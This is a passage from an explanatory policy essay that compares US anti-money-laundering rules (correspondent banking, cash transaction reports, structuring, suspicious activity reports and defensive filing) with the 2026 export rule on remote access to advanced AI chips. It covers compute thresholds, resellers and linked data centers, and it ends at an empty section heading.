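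The argument is that Coral is better placed than the New York bank to check the hotel. Coral has met the hotel's owners, can read their documents, and has a legal duty to examine them, with a supervisor who can punish it for failing. The New York bank, 8,000 miles away, would do the same checks less well, and the cost of repeating them would make many small respondents not worth serving.

The correspondent instead has to understand the respondent's business and controls, judge how well the respondent's home country supervises it, and monitor the payments. If a payment does not fit the expected pattern, the correspondent asks the respondent about it and may also ask about the customer involved. A respondent that will not answer may lose the account. The guidance on nesting is similar. The New York bank should know whether Coral serves other banks, what kinds of banks they are, where they operate,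 and how Coral checks them, but it does not have to check Reef's customers itself.

A stricter standard applies to payable-through accounts, which a respondent's customers can use directly, for example by writing checks on them. The correspondent must be satisfied that the respondent has checked those customers and can supply information about them on request.

This division of labor assumes that the respondent is honest and properly supervised. The case of Clearstream, a Luxembourg company that holds securities for banks, shows how the arrangement can fail. In a January 2014 settlement, the US Treasury's sanctions office described how a New York institution held securities for Clearstream in an account that pooled the assets of Clearstream's customers. Some of those assets belonged to Iran's central bank, which US sanctions barred from using American financial services.

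In December 2007 Clearstream told the sanctions office that it had decided to end its Iranian business. Two months later it moved Iranian securities with a face value of about $2.8 billion into another European bank's account at Clearstream. The name on the account changed, but Iran's central bank still owned the securities, and the sanctions office concluded that Clearstream had reason to know this. The arrangement lasted until June 2008. Clearstream paid about $152 million to settle what the office called apparent violations.

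The account in New York was in Clearstream's name throughout, and the settlement attributes knowledge of the real owner to Clearstream, not to the New York institution. This case involved securities rather than payments, but as with Reef, the American institution depended on an intermediary that had reason to know the truth.

### Three kinds of indirect computing customer

A compute provider can have indirect customers in several ways. A cloud reseller buys capacity in bulk and sells it to others, much as Coral gives Reef access to dollars. Another company may lease whole servers and sublet them. The data center then supplies power, cooling and a network connection, but may have no role in deciding who logs in. A model developer may also itself use the chips to build or run a model for someone else.

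Suppose a data center in Malaysia rents 2,000 H100s to a Japanese reseller, which sublets 1,000 of them to a Shanghai company. The data center knows the reseller's name, how many chips it rents and how much they are used. If the reseller runs its own system of user accounts, the data center may have no record of the Shanghai company. If the reseller instead trains a model on the Shanghai company's behalf, the Shanghai company never needs to connect to the data center. Their arrangement would then appear in a contract that the data center has not signed.

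### How far the 2026 rule reaches

The remote-access rule covers all three arrangements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies the license requirement to data centers that provide "direct or indirect access" to computing "to or for" a company from a restricted country. The word "for" matters most when a developer does the work, because the restricted company can benefit without using a chip itself. In the sublet example, the 1,000 H100s total about 15.8 million aggregate TPP, above the 12 million threshold, so the requirement applies even though the data center's own customer is Japanese.

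The rule covers middlemen who train models for a restricted company or supply models to one. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) points out that a middleman who only participates in the training counts too. Supplying models could be a very broad category. If a developer sells the same model to a thousand companies, one of them Chinese, it is unclear how much of the developer's computing counts as being for the Chinese company. Counting all of it would let one small sale determine whether the rule applies, while counting a share would require usage information that the data center does not have.

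The checks that go with this prohibition are narrower than the prohibition itself. Under the rule, as quoted by the National Law Review, a chip seller should obtain information about the data center's customer checks, including whether "any data center customers" have owners in restricted countries. Read literally, that phrase covers the Japanese reseller but not the Shanghai company behind it. Yet the seller needs a license if it knows, in export law's broad sense, that the Shanghai company will get the computing, so a careful seller will also ask about resale.

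Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that data centers will need new terms in their contracts with customers, and that those customers will need new terms with their own customers. Katten, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), recommends that data centers ban resale to restricted companies and reserve the right to audit customers, suspend service and terminate the contract. It also advises data centers to ask customers what they will use the computing for, including whether they will train models. It thinks an "opaque reseller or broker arrangement" is among the features that could bring a project under the license requirement.

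These terms are useful, but a ban on resale is mostly a promise by the customer. The audit right is more useful if the data center exercises it, because it can then check whether the customer has kept that promise. Lenders may also insist on such terms, since Katten advises banks that finance data centers to add export-control questions to their own checks.

The rule also applies to hardware as it moves through the supply chain. Export law often exempts American parts that make up a small enough share of a foreign product's value. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that companies cannot rely on this exemption if anyone in the supply chain knows of a forbidden use. A foreign manufacturer that puts American chips into its servers therefore also has to consider the customers of the data centers that use them.

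### A reported case in Indonesia

The Wall Street Journal described one such supply chain in November 2025. Aivres, a California server company, sold 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 servers to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat's customer for the computing was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. INF Tech told the newspaper that it did no research with military applications and complied with US export controls.

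The export rules, as companies then generally understood them, allowed such rentals, and Indosat knew who its customer was. The case shows how many companies can stand between a chip and its user. Nvidia was three steps from INF Tech, and Aivres was two. The National Law Review estimates that each rack has about 2.59 million TPP, so 32 racks have about 83 million, almost seven times the new threshold. If Aivres made the same sale for the same customer today, it would need a license under the remote-access requirement. It would also need one because Indonesia is on the list of five countries.

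BIS's new reading of its 2023 control makes the earlier sale harder to judge. The control would apply if INF Tech used more than half of the data center's computing, and whether it did depends on what else Indosat ran there.

### Comparing the two answers

The chip seller's duty resembles the Wolfsberg questionnaire because both collect information about someone else's checks. The prohibition itself is closer to section 313, which also applies when the forbidden user is a customer of the account holder. But section 313 covers a narrow class of institutions that have few legitimate reasons to exist. The remote-access rule covers every company from China and the other restricted countries, including ordinary businesses, so a data center has many more possible indirect users to consider.

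A correspondent bank also sees each of its respondent's payments and can question any of them, whereas a chip seller may see nothing after delivery. The data center can monitor a reseller's use and cut the reseller off, much as the New York bank can close Coral's account. Duties to look into indirect customers therefore make more sense for data centers than for chip sellers.

FATF could tell banks to rely on respondents because the respondents have legal duties to check their own customers. Cloud resellers in most countries have no comparable duty and no supervisor who tests their work. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have covered foreign resellers of American cloud services, but the department never finalized it. BIS also has no close equivalent of section 319(b), under which a foreign bank must name an American agent and produce its records or lose its account. BIS's main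 leverage over a foreign reseller is indirect, through the data center's need for more chips.

The standard for payable-through accounts would suit sublet computing better than the general rule for correspondent accounts, because the final customer uses the machines directly. A data center could require a reseller to check anyone to whom it sublets a large cluster and to supply the customer's name and ownership papers on request. The data center could start with resellers that rent more than about 760 H100s, since a smaller one could not exceed the threshold alone. That would leave out most small resellers, though it might miss several that serve the same company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule does not make clear whether a data center must add together the computing it provides to separate restricted customers. If it must, BIS would need to explain how data centers should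 count customers they cannot see.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule on chip sales to China, already requires license applicants to list remote users from certain countries. A similar list from large resellers would help identify who uses sublet chips, but it would not identify a company that only commissions a model, because that company never uses the chips. The data center would have to ask the developer who commissioned the model, and would usually have only the developer's contract to check the answer against.

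## Fixed reporting thresholds and structuring

The furniture importer's $9,000 deposits were each small enough to avoid a currency transaction report. The report lists the names, addresses and identification numbers of the person making the transaction and anyone that person is acting for. The bank normally has 15 days to send it to FinCEN. Casinos and money services businesses (shops that cash checks, change currency or wire money) file the same form. These reports make up about three-quarters of all filings under the Bank Secrecy Act.

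In the 1970 act, Congress asked for reports that would be highly useful to investigators, but it did not set the dollar threshold. The Treasury set it at $10,000 in a 1972 regulation and has never adjusted it for inflation, so it covers more transactions as prices rise. A restaurant that took in $2,000 of cash a day in 1972 was far below the threshold. With the same number of diners at 2023 prices, it would take in more than $14,000 a day, and its bank would have to report each day's deposit unless the bank had exempted the restaurant.

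*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), calculates that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023. Filings of these reports rose from 12.9 million in fiscal 2002 to 20.9 million in fiscal 2023. Inflation probably explains part of the rise, and some banks told GAO that software had also increased filings because it is better than tellers at spotting related transactions.

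### How often investigators use the reports

GAO analyzed FinCEN's data on the 167 million reports that firms filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023 and found that investigators had opened about 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's online portal. In 2023, they opened fewer than 3 percent, counting those opened through some agencies' internal systems as well. A threshold adjusted for inflation would have cut filings by at least 90 percent every year. A $20,000 threshold would have cut them by 65 percent in 2023.

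These counts are rough. An investigator can read part of a report in a list of search results without opening it, while thousands of reports in a bulk download can count as opened even if nobody reads them. The reports can also be useful even if few are opened, because investigators search them when they have a suspect. About 91 percent of agencies called them important to their work. But about 90 percent said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64 percent said they could have done so with similar efficiency.

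About three-quarters of the agencies thought a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime. The IRS's criminal investigation division argues the same, reporting that nearly half of the investigations it opened in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with at least one currency transaction report below $20,000 (IRS, 2026). The median amounts on the reports in its cases were $12,000 for cash in and $12,543 for cash out.

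Those medians are weaker evidence than they look. Most reports are for less than $20,000, so the median would be low even if the IRS had picked its suspects at random. A suspect who runs a cash business will also have reports on file whether or not those reports helped the investigation. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 11.7 percent of its investigations started from a Bank Secrecy Act filing. Of those, 9.2 percent started from a currency transaction report, which is about 1 percent of all its investigations.

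GAO's data also support the IRS's view that the size of a transaction is a poor guide to a report's usefulness. In 2023 investigators opened 3.4 percent of the reports above $50,000 and 2.2 percent of the rest. Because small reports are so numerous, more than half of those they opened were for $20,000 or less. A $20,000 threshold would therefore have removed many of the reports investigators opened, along with a larger number they did not open.

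The type of firm that files a report is a better guide to whether investigators will open it. Investigators opened nearly 10 percent of recent reports from money services businesses and under 3 percent of those from banks. The Treasury could therefore raise the threshold for banks and keep the current one for money services businesses. GAO suggested either a higher threshold or wider exemptions. Banks can already exempt some regular business customers, but large banks told GAO that an exemption takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the reports.

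### Splitting cash to stay below the line

Anyone who knows about the $10,000 threshold can try to stay under it. In 1987 the Treasury responded with a rule that a bank must add together and report cash transactions totaling more than $10,000 in one business day if it knows they are by or for the same person. Two $6,000 deposits at different branches on a Monday therefore lead to a report. The importer's $9,000 deposits on separate days do not, and neither would deposits at separate banks.

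Even this limited rule has caused confusion. Some banks told GAO that they identify everyone who deposits cash, while others said they identify only people who deposit at least $500, or only those who deposit more than $10,000. When a company has many locations, adding up its cash deposits can produce a report with hundreds of names, which investigators find hard to read.

The 1986 law against structuring covers the remaining gap, and it applies even if the money is entirely lawful.

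The Supreme Court narrowed the offense in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it would have to report the payment and lent him a limousine to visit nearby banks. He bought cashier's checks at several of them, each for less than $10,000. The government proved that he knew about the banks' reporting duty and meant to avoid it. By five votes to four, the court held that the government also had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, because the law punished only "willful" violations.

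Congress removed the willfulness requirement for structuring later that year. Prosecutors must still prove that a defendant meant to prevent a report, but they no longer have to prove that he knew this was a crime. The change made the law easier to enforce against launderers, and also against shopkeepers who split their deposits to save the bank paperwork.

The IRS could also seize structured money through civil forfeiture, without charging its owner. In 2013 it took nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa. She said her mother had advised her to keep deposits under $10,000 to spare the bank paperwork. The same year it took about $35,000 from Terry Dehko, a Michigan grocer who had good reason to deposit cash often because his insurance covered no more than $10,000 of it in the store. Both eventually got their money back. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector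 general for tax administration reviewed a sample of such seizures and found that about nine in ten involved lawfully earned money.

In 2014 the IRS said it would generally stop seizing structured money from lawful sources, and in 2019 Congress put a similar limit into law. Structuring lawful money is still an offense, but the IRS may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from a crime or the owner split it to hide some other crime.

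Many investigators told GAO that criminals who try to stay below the reporting threshold behave in ways that banks notice, as the importer did. That is an argument for keeping the threshold even if nobody reads the reports it triggers. Financial firms describe more than 900,000 instances of apparent structuring in their suspicious activity reports each year. A higher threshold would let criminals deposit more before they had to risk being noticed, but it would also free many innocent customers from suspicion.

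### Moves to lower and raise the thresholds

FinCEN can order extra reporting in a particular area for up to 180 days at a time. In 2025, as part of a campaign against Mexican drug cartels, it required money services businesses in parts of the southwest border region to report cash transactions of $200 or more. It raised the threshold to $1,000 that September. Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Expanded Southwest Border Geographic Targeting Order* (2026) describes a March 2026 version that covered parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas. The current order runs from September 3, 2026, to March 1, 2027, and covers only parts of Texas and New Mexico, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). Courts have blocked the orders for some businesses.

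The lower threshold had produced 700,000 reports from 86 businesses by February 23, 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Mom-and-pop stores affected by Trump admin's anti-money laundering measure*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian. By comparison, GAO's figures imply that all the money services businesses in the country filed roughly 840,000 ordinary currency transaction reports in fiscal 2023. The government estimates that each border report takes 24 minutes, or 280,000 hours for all 700,000. How often investigators open such firms' reports suggests that FinCEN chose the right kind of business, but many people pay $1,000 or more in monthly rent, so a threshold that low covers many ordinary transactions.

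In November 2026, FinCEN withdrew another proposal to lower a threshold. Banks must keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more and, under the travel rule, send information about the sender and recipient along with the money. In 2020, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the recordkeeping threshold to $250 for transfers into or out of the United States, and FinCEN proposed the same for the travel rule. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that the agencies received nearly 3,000 comments, some warning that the change would push people who send money home toward less supervised services.

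Pressure has grown to raise the main thresholds. In June 2026, House Republicans asked FinCEN to raise them (Orrick, 2026). In July, FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers that the Treasury's leadership was discussing an increase (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury was working on increases that would depend on how long a bank had known the customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

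The Treasury does not appear to have published a formal proposal since then. Congress had already ordered it to review the thresholds by January 2022, and GAO found the review still unfinished in mid-2024. A higher reporting threshold for established customers would spare many small businesses from being reported, but launderers could buy old companies with long banking histories to take advantage of it.

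### What the compute threshold measures

The 2026 remote-access rule also depends on a fixed number, 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. To find a chip's TPP, one multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, that is:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its rating is the same at either precision. Dividing the threshold by the rating gives the number of chips:

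12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data center therefore crosses the line with 758 H100s, the figure that the National Law Review also gives.

Other AI rules have set thresholds based on the total operations in a training run, most commonly 10²⁶. President Biden's 2023 executive order used this threshold for reporting, and a January 2025 export rule used it to decide which privately held models needed a license, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The remote-access rule removed the export rule's control on models, as Holland & Knight notes.

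The two kinds of threshold are far apart. Suppose that the chips achieve 40 percent of their peak speed in training. The calculation for 758 H100s is:

758 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (3.0 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 10.6 years

With 8-bit numbers and the same utilization, the run would still take more than five years. To finish in 100 days at 16-bit precision, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s, nearly 40 times the number that triggers the license requirement.

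Aggregate TPP measures how fast a customer could compute, while 10²⁶ operations is an amount of work. A capacity limit suits a licensing rule because a data center can check it when it signs the contract. A limit on total operations would require someone to meter the work for months and decide which jobs belonged to the same model. But a capacity limit doesn't account for how long the customer uses the chips. As law firms quote the rule, a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s for any length of time and stay below the limit.

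A company can train a capable model with that many chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, among the strongest openly available models when it came out in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, excluding earlier experiments. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips. A cluster of 757 H100s could supply that many hours in about five months. The threshold keeps Chinese companies from renting a frontier-scale cluster without a license, but not from training capable models abroad.

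### Linked data centers

BIS's rule on linked data centers works like the bank aggregation rule. If three linked sites each provide 300 H100s to Chinese companies, none exceeds the licensing threshold alone, but together they provide about 14.2 million aggregate TPP and need a license. Katten describes linked sites as those that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole, and Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) refers to a "unified resource pool".

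Cloud companies connect their sites for ordinary reasons, such as keeping backups, so they will need to know how close a connection has to be before it counts. Banks have interpreted the cash rule differently, which suggests that BIS should illustrate this with examples.

The clause adds up computing across connected sites, whereas a bank adds up one person's cash. Neither method lets a firm see what the same customer does at an unrelated firm. Computing work, like cash, can be divided. But customers also use several providers to get a better price or guard against breakdowns, so dividing the work is no better evidence of evasion than Dehko's frequent deposits were. A fair penalty would depend on intent, as the structuring offense does. US prosecutors would also struggle to reach a customer in Shanghai. BIS instead threatens to put those involved in evasion on its export blacklist or temporarily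 ban them from receiving American exports.

### How a compute threshold ages

Inflation took 51 years to reduce the real value of $10,000 to about a seventh of its 1972 level. The price of computing is falling much faster. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* estimates that the cost of AI hardware has fallen by about 30 percent a year. If that continues, a fixed amount of computing power will cost a seventh as much in under six years, and many more customers will be able to afford 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. It also takes fewer of the newer chips to reach that threshold. The National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s exceed it, as do 223 of its B300s, which would fit in four racks.

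Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let a developer train an equally good model with less computing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. The paper could account for a gain of about 7,000 times, and found that most of this gain depended on training at large scale, while small models had improved far more slowly. It is therefore uncertain how well the estimate applies to a cluster just below the BIS threshold, but such a cluster should still be able to train better models over time.

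The Treasury could adjust its $10,000 threshold with a single price index. BIS can't do the same, because cheaper chips are a reason to raise its threshold and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The choice depends on the rule's purpose. If BIS wants to stay ahead of Chinese developers by a certain margin, it can raise the threshold as the largest clusters grow. If it wants to deny them a particular capability, it has to lower the threshold as that capability takes less computing, which will bring more ordinary businesses under the rule. BIS could state its purpose and set a date for reviewing the threshold, neither of which the Treasury did in 1972.

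## Suspicious activity reports and how much they are used

A bank files a currency transaction report whenever a cash transaction exceeds a fixed amount, but it files a suspicious activity report when someone judges that a transaction looks wrong. That judgment can catch activity that no threshold would, but it also lets an overcautious bank report far more transactions than it suspects.

### How a bank makes a report

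Analysts close most of the alerts that a bank's monitoring software raises, usually because they find an ordinary explanation, such as the sale of a house. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for a 2018 report. In 2017, those institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts.

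If the analyst finds no explanation, an investigator or a committee decides whether to file a report. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), an institution must file when the transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has "reason to suspect" that, for example, the money comes from crime. A bank that suspected nothing can therefore break the law if an examiner later concludes that it should have been suspicious.

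The report form has boxes for names, account numbers and amounts, but its most useful part is usually the narrative, where the bank explains in plain words why it is suspicious. For the furniture importer, the analyst would list the cash deposits by date and branch, then explain why the deposits and the wire transfer don't match the business the company had described.

A bank usually has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 days if it cannot identify a suspect, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. If the activity continues, the bank can cover the next 90 days in a follow-up report. In an example from the credit union regulator, NCUA (2025), a bank that files its first report on day 30 files the follow-up on day 150.

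Keeping the report secret stops suspects from moving their money or destroying evidence, but it also leaves an innocent customer no chance to correct a mistake. Federal law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report, so a mistaken one does the bank little harm.

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2022, 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in 2025. The 2025 total is about 13,000 a day and roughly twice the 2.3 million GAO gives for 2019. More fraud, better software and more cautious banks could each explain part of the growth, but the totals do not show how much each contributed.

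### Rare crimes and false alarms

Even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. In an invented example, a bank has one million customers, ten of whom are criminals. Its software flags 90 percent of the criminals and 1 percent of the innocent customers. The bank then makes the software more sensitive, so that it flags 99 percent of the criminals and 5 percent of the innocent.

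| | First setting | More sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals flagged | 9 | About 10 |
| Innocent customers flagged | About 10,000 | About 50,000 |
| Criminals as a share of all flags | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 5,000 |

The more sensitive setting catches one more criminal and flags 40,000 more innocent people. At the first setting, the software could flag only nine innocent customers out of a million if half its flags were to be right.

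Analysts can remove many of the false alarms. If they clear 95 percent of the innocent customers flagged at the first setting and keep 90 percent of the criminals, the bank will report about 500 innocent customers and eight criminals, so more than 98 percent of the people reported will have done nothing wrong. Real reports should be correct more often, because they also cover fraud and other crimes that are far more common than the crime in this example.

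### Takáts's model of crying wolf

Reporting customers mainly to avoid blame is called defensive filing. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts built a formal model of why banks do this and what harm it causes. The title refers to the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that people ignored him when a wolf came.

The model has a bank, a government and a transaction that may be money laundering. The bank and the government both know how common laundering is, but neither is certain whether this transaction is laundering. If the bank pays to monitor the transaction, it gets a signal, either high (suspicious) or low, that is correct more often than not. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not the signal itself, because a short form cannot convey everything the bank knows about a customer.

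The government then decides how hard to investigate, and puts more effort into transactions that are more likely to be laundering. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but not for reporting an innocent customer.

Takáts works mostly in symbols, but the argument is easier to follow with invented numbers. In this example, 100 of 1,000 transactions are laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90 percent of the time. The signal is high for 90 of the laundering transactions and 90 of the 900 innocent ones. If the bank reports only these 180 transactions, half of its reports are correct, and only 10 of the 820 unreported transactions are laundering.

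The government uncovers 41 percent of the laundering among reported transactions and 1 percent among unreported ones. Without useful reports, it would have to spread its effort evenly and would uncover about 8 percent. The table shows the results of each reporting policy.

| What the bank reports | Reports | Reports that are correct | Laundering uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | None | 8 of 100 |
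| High signals only | 180 | 50% | 37 of 100 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 10% | 8 of 100 |

A bank that reports every transaction helps the government no more than a bank that reports none, because the government already knew that 10 percent of transactions were laundering. Takáts calls this diluting information.

The size of the fine determines which policy the bank chooses. Assume that a report costs the bank $100. If the bank does not report a low-signal transaction, it will be fined only if the transaction is laundering (10 chances in 820) and the government uncovers it (1 chance in 100). The expected fine equals the cost of a report when the fine is $820,000:

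(10 ÷ 820) × 0.01 × $820,000 = $100

With any larger fine, the bank saves money by reporting everything. A fine can also be too small. If monitoring costs $27 a transaction, then monitoring and reporting the high signals costs an average of $45 a transaction. This protects the bank from a fine on 9 percent of transactions, each with a 1 percent chance of discovery, so it is worth doing only if the fine is at least $50,000:

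0.09 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $45

Fines between $50,000 and $820,000 therefore lead the bank to monitor its customers and report only those it really suspects.

Takáts concludes from this range that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. A government that takes laundering more seriously will investigate more, which makes each fine more likely. If it doubles its efforts in this example, both limits halve, and a $500,000 fine that used to work now makes the bank report everything. Takáts thinks the United States made the mistake of increasing fines along with investigations after September 11.

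He suggests that the government could lower fines, or promise banks with a good reporting record that it won't fine them for a time. It could also charge a fee for each report, because every extra report makes the others less informative, and return the money to the industry as a whole. In the example, a $100 fee would double the upper limit to $1.64 million. Automation has the opposite effect. If filing a report cost less than $3.75, no fine could make the bank both monitor its customers and report selectively.

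The model leaves out the content of reports. In practice, an investigator who already has a suspect can search for the name, so even a million irrelevant reports about other people will hardly get in the way. Such reports do more harm when investigators are searching for new suspects.

### Evidence of defensive filing

Takáts compares his predictions with American data. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings grew by about 20,000 reports a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Meanwhile, federal prosecutions in which money laundering was the most serious charge peaked in 1999 and then declined.

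This fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because prosecutors' priorities also changed after September 11. A 2005 FinCEN statement supports Takáts more directly. FinCEN was concerned that institutions increasingly thought they could stay out of trouble by filing more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious." FinCEN receives the reports and had little reason to invent the problem, but its statement does not measure how common defensive filing was.

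*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) is the most careful test. It studied 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, of which regulators inspected 325, and compared the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change at similar uninspected banks. Inspections raised the number of reports by about 18 percent. Nearly all of this increase came from banks that regulators reprimanded or otherwise acted against.

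Italy's financial intelligence unit scores each report for risk. By its scores, high-risk and low-risk reports from those banks rose by similar amounts, so the high-risk share did not change significantly. That share should have fallen if the banks were filing needless reports. By the banks' own scores, it rose by about seven percentage points, though the researchers acknowledge that the banks may have wanted to look more diligent.

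The study is good evidence that pressure on banks does not always make their reports worse, but it has limits. Regulators did not choose which banks to inspect at random, the main comparison covers only the quarters around an inspection, and the study judges reports by risk scores rather than convictions. The researchers also worked for the Bank of Italy and its intelligence unit, the two agencies that carried out the inspections. The result is consistent with Takáts, who expects fines to improve reporting until they become too large, because Italian banks may have been below that point.

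dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?*, reach the opposite conclusion about Italy. They studied the years after 2009, when the country began asking banks to rely more on their own judgment of risk. Dismissals rose from 7.5 percent of the laundering reports that the intelligence unit analyzed in 2008 to 20.7 percent in 2009, then fell to about 5 percent by 2012. The researchers attribute the rise to banks that reported on thinner evidence, and the fall to the unit's new computer system.

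That is possible, but their statistical analysis adds little support. They cannot observe how much evidence a bank requires before it files, so they estimate it from the number of reports relative to the number of crimes. They then compare this estimate with the number of reports, so the two are related partly because one is calculated from the other. Their argument also depends on laundering falling when banks require more evidence, but the coefficients in their results table have the opposite sign.

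Defensive filing almost certainly happens, since American banks can be penalized for failing to file a report but not for filing an unnecessary one. But none of this research shows what share of the 4.8 million annual reports are defensive.

### What investigators do with the reports

Banks often complain that they hear nothing after filing suspicious activity reports. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, the institutions that kept track said law enforcement had followed up on a median of 4 percent of their reports. The institute wants lighter reporting duties, and its figure understates how much the reports are used, because investigators can read them in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. The figure is still a useful sign of how seldom a report leads investigators to ask the bank for more.

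FinCEN presents a much more favorable picture. Agencies ran almost 64 million searches of Bank Secrecy Act reports in fiscal 2025, more than 61 million of them through their own systems. Suspicious activity or currency transaction reports were linked to 47.6 percent of the FBI's active investigations in its organized-crime drug program, 38.8 percent in complex financial crime, and 15.1 percent in international terrorism. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with some link to the reports, and 2,795 were convicted.

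These figures do not show how often a report made a difference. The FBI may have found its suspect through an informant and discovered the report later.

The IRS reports that 11.7 percent of the criminal investigations it opened in fiscal 2025 began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, while 88.6 percent had at least one filing linked to the main subject. It traces 89.3 percent of the investigations that began with a filing to a suspicious activity report, or about one in ten of all its investigations. In many of the rest, a report may still have led investigators to an account or partner they didn't know about, since they searched the filings in 94 percent of their cases. The share of cases in which filings were useful therefore lies somewhere between 11.7 and 88.6 percent, and the published figures do not narrow it further.

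FinCEN also notes that IRS cases with filings had a 98 percent conviction rate. It gives no rate for cases without filings, so the number does not show that the reports helped.

FinCEN counts about 20,000 suspicious activity reports on people under investigation in five FBI programs in fiscal 2025, equal to about 0.4 percent of the reports filed that year. Other agencies also use the reports, and some reports will matter years later, so this figure does not measure the share that is useful. But it explains how banks can find that most of their reports lead nowhere while investigators find reports in many of their cases.

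FinCEN surveys the people who use its search tool, and about 1,400 responded in fiscal 2025. Of these, 90 percent said the data had helped identify new leads, and 86 percent said they had used it to open a new investigation or examination. In a footnote, FinCEN warns that fewer than 80 percent of those surveyed responded and that it did not check whether respondents differed from nonrespondents. People who find the database useful may be more likely to answer a survey about it. FinCEN also asked only whether the data had ever helped, and users could truthfully say yes even if most reports were useless.

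Better figures are scarce because most agencies do not collect them. Congress told the Justice Department to publish annual statistics on how often reports contributed to arrests and convictions. According to GAO, none of the agencies the department contacted supplied these statistics for its first annual report. The department said that agencies' computer systems made it hard to connect a report with the outcome of a case. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act*, a 2019 audit with later updates, describes a study FinCEN finished in 2020, which found that agencies kept such data inconsistently or not at all. The Justice Department has since surveyed its agencies and added statistics to its second annual report. Without data linking reports to case outcomes, FinCEN cannot tell banks which kinds of report to stop filing.

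### The October 2025 guidance

On October 9, 2025, FinCEN and four federal regulators of banks and credit unions issued guidance meant to reduce needless work. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) describes it as a response to long-standing requests from the industry. It covers four points:

- **Cash near the threshold:** A bank does not have to file a suspicious activity report merely because a transaction is close to $10,000. It still needs some reason to suspect a crime, as Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains.
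- **Reviews after filing:** A bank does not have to carry out a separate review to see whether the reported activity has continued.
- **Repeat reports:** A bank does not have to update a report every 90 days. Earlier guidance had only suggested this, but many treated it as a requirement, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity*.
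- **Decisions not to file:** A bank does not have to write down why it decided against a report.

The first point could have the largest effect, because banks report apparent structuring so often. The importer's bank would still have to file a report, because the unexplained cash and the wire transfer gave it other reasons for suspicion.

The last point addresses an incentive that Takáts's model leaves out. If a bank has to justify every decision not to file, filing can be easier even when nobody suspects anything. Removing that paperwork works like a small reporting fee, because it makes filing less attractive relative to not filing. But the guidance did not change the penalties for missing a report, so a cautious bank may go on recording its reasons in case an examiner asks for them years later.

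FinCEN's latest annual figures end on September 30, 2025, nine days before the guidance came out. They therefore cannot show whether it reduced filing.

### Suspicious activity in a data center

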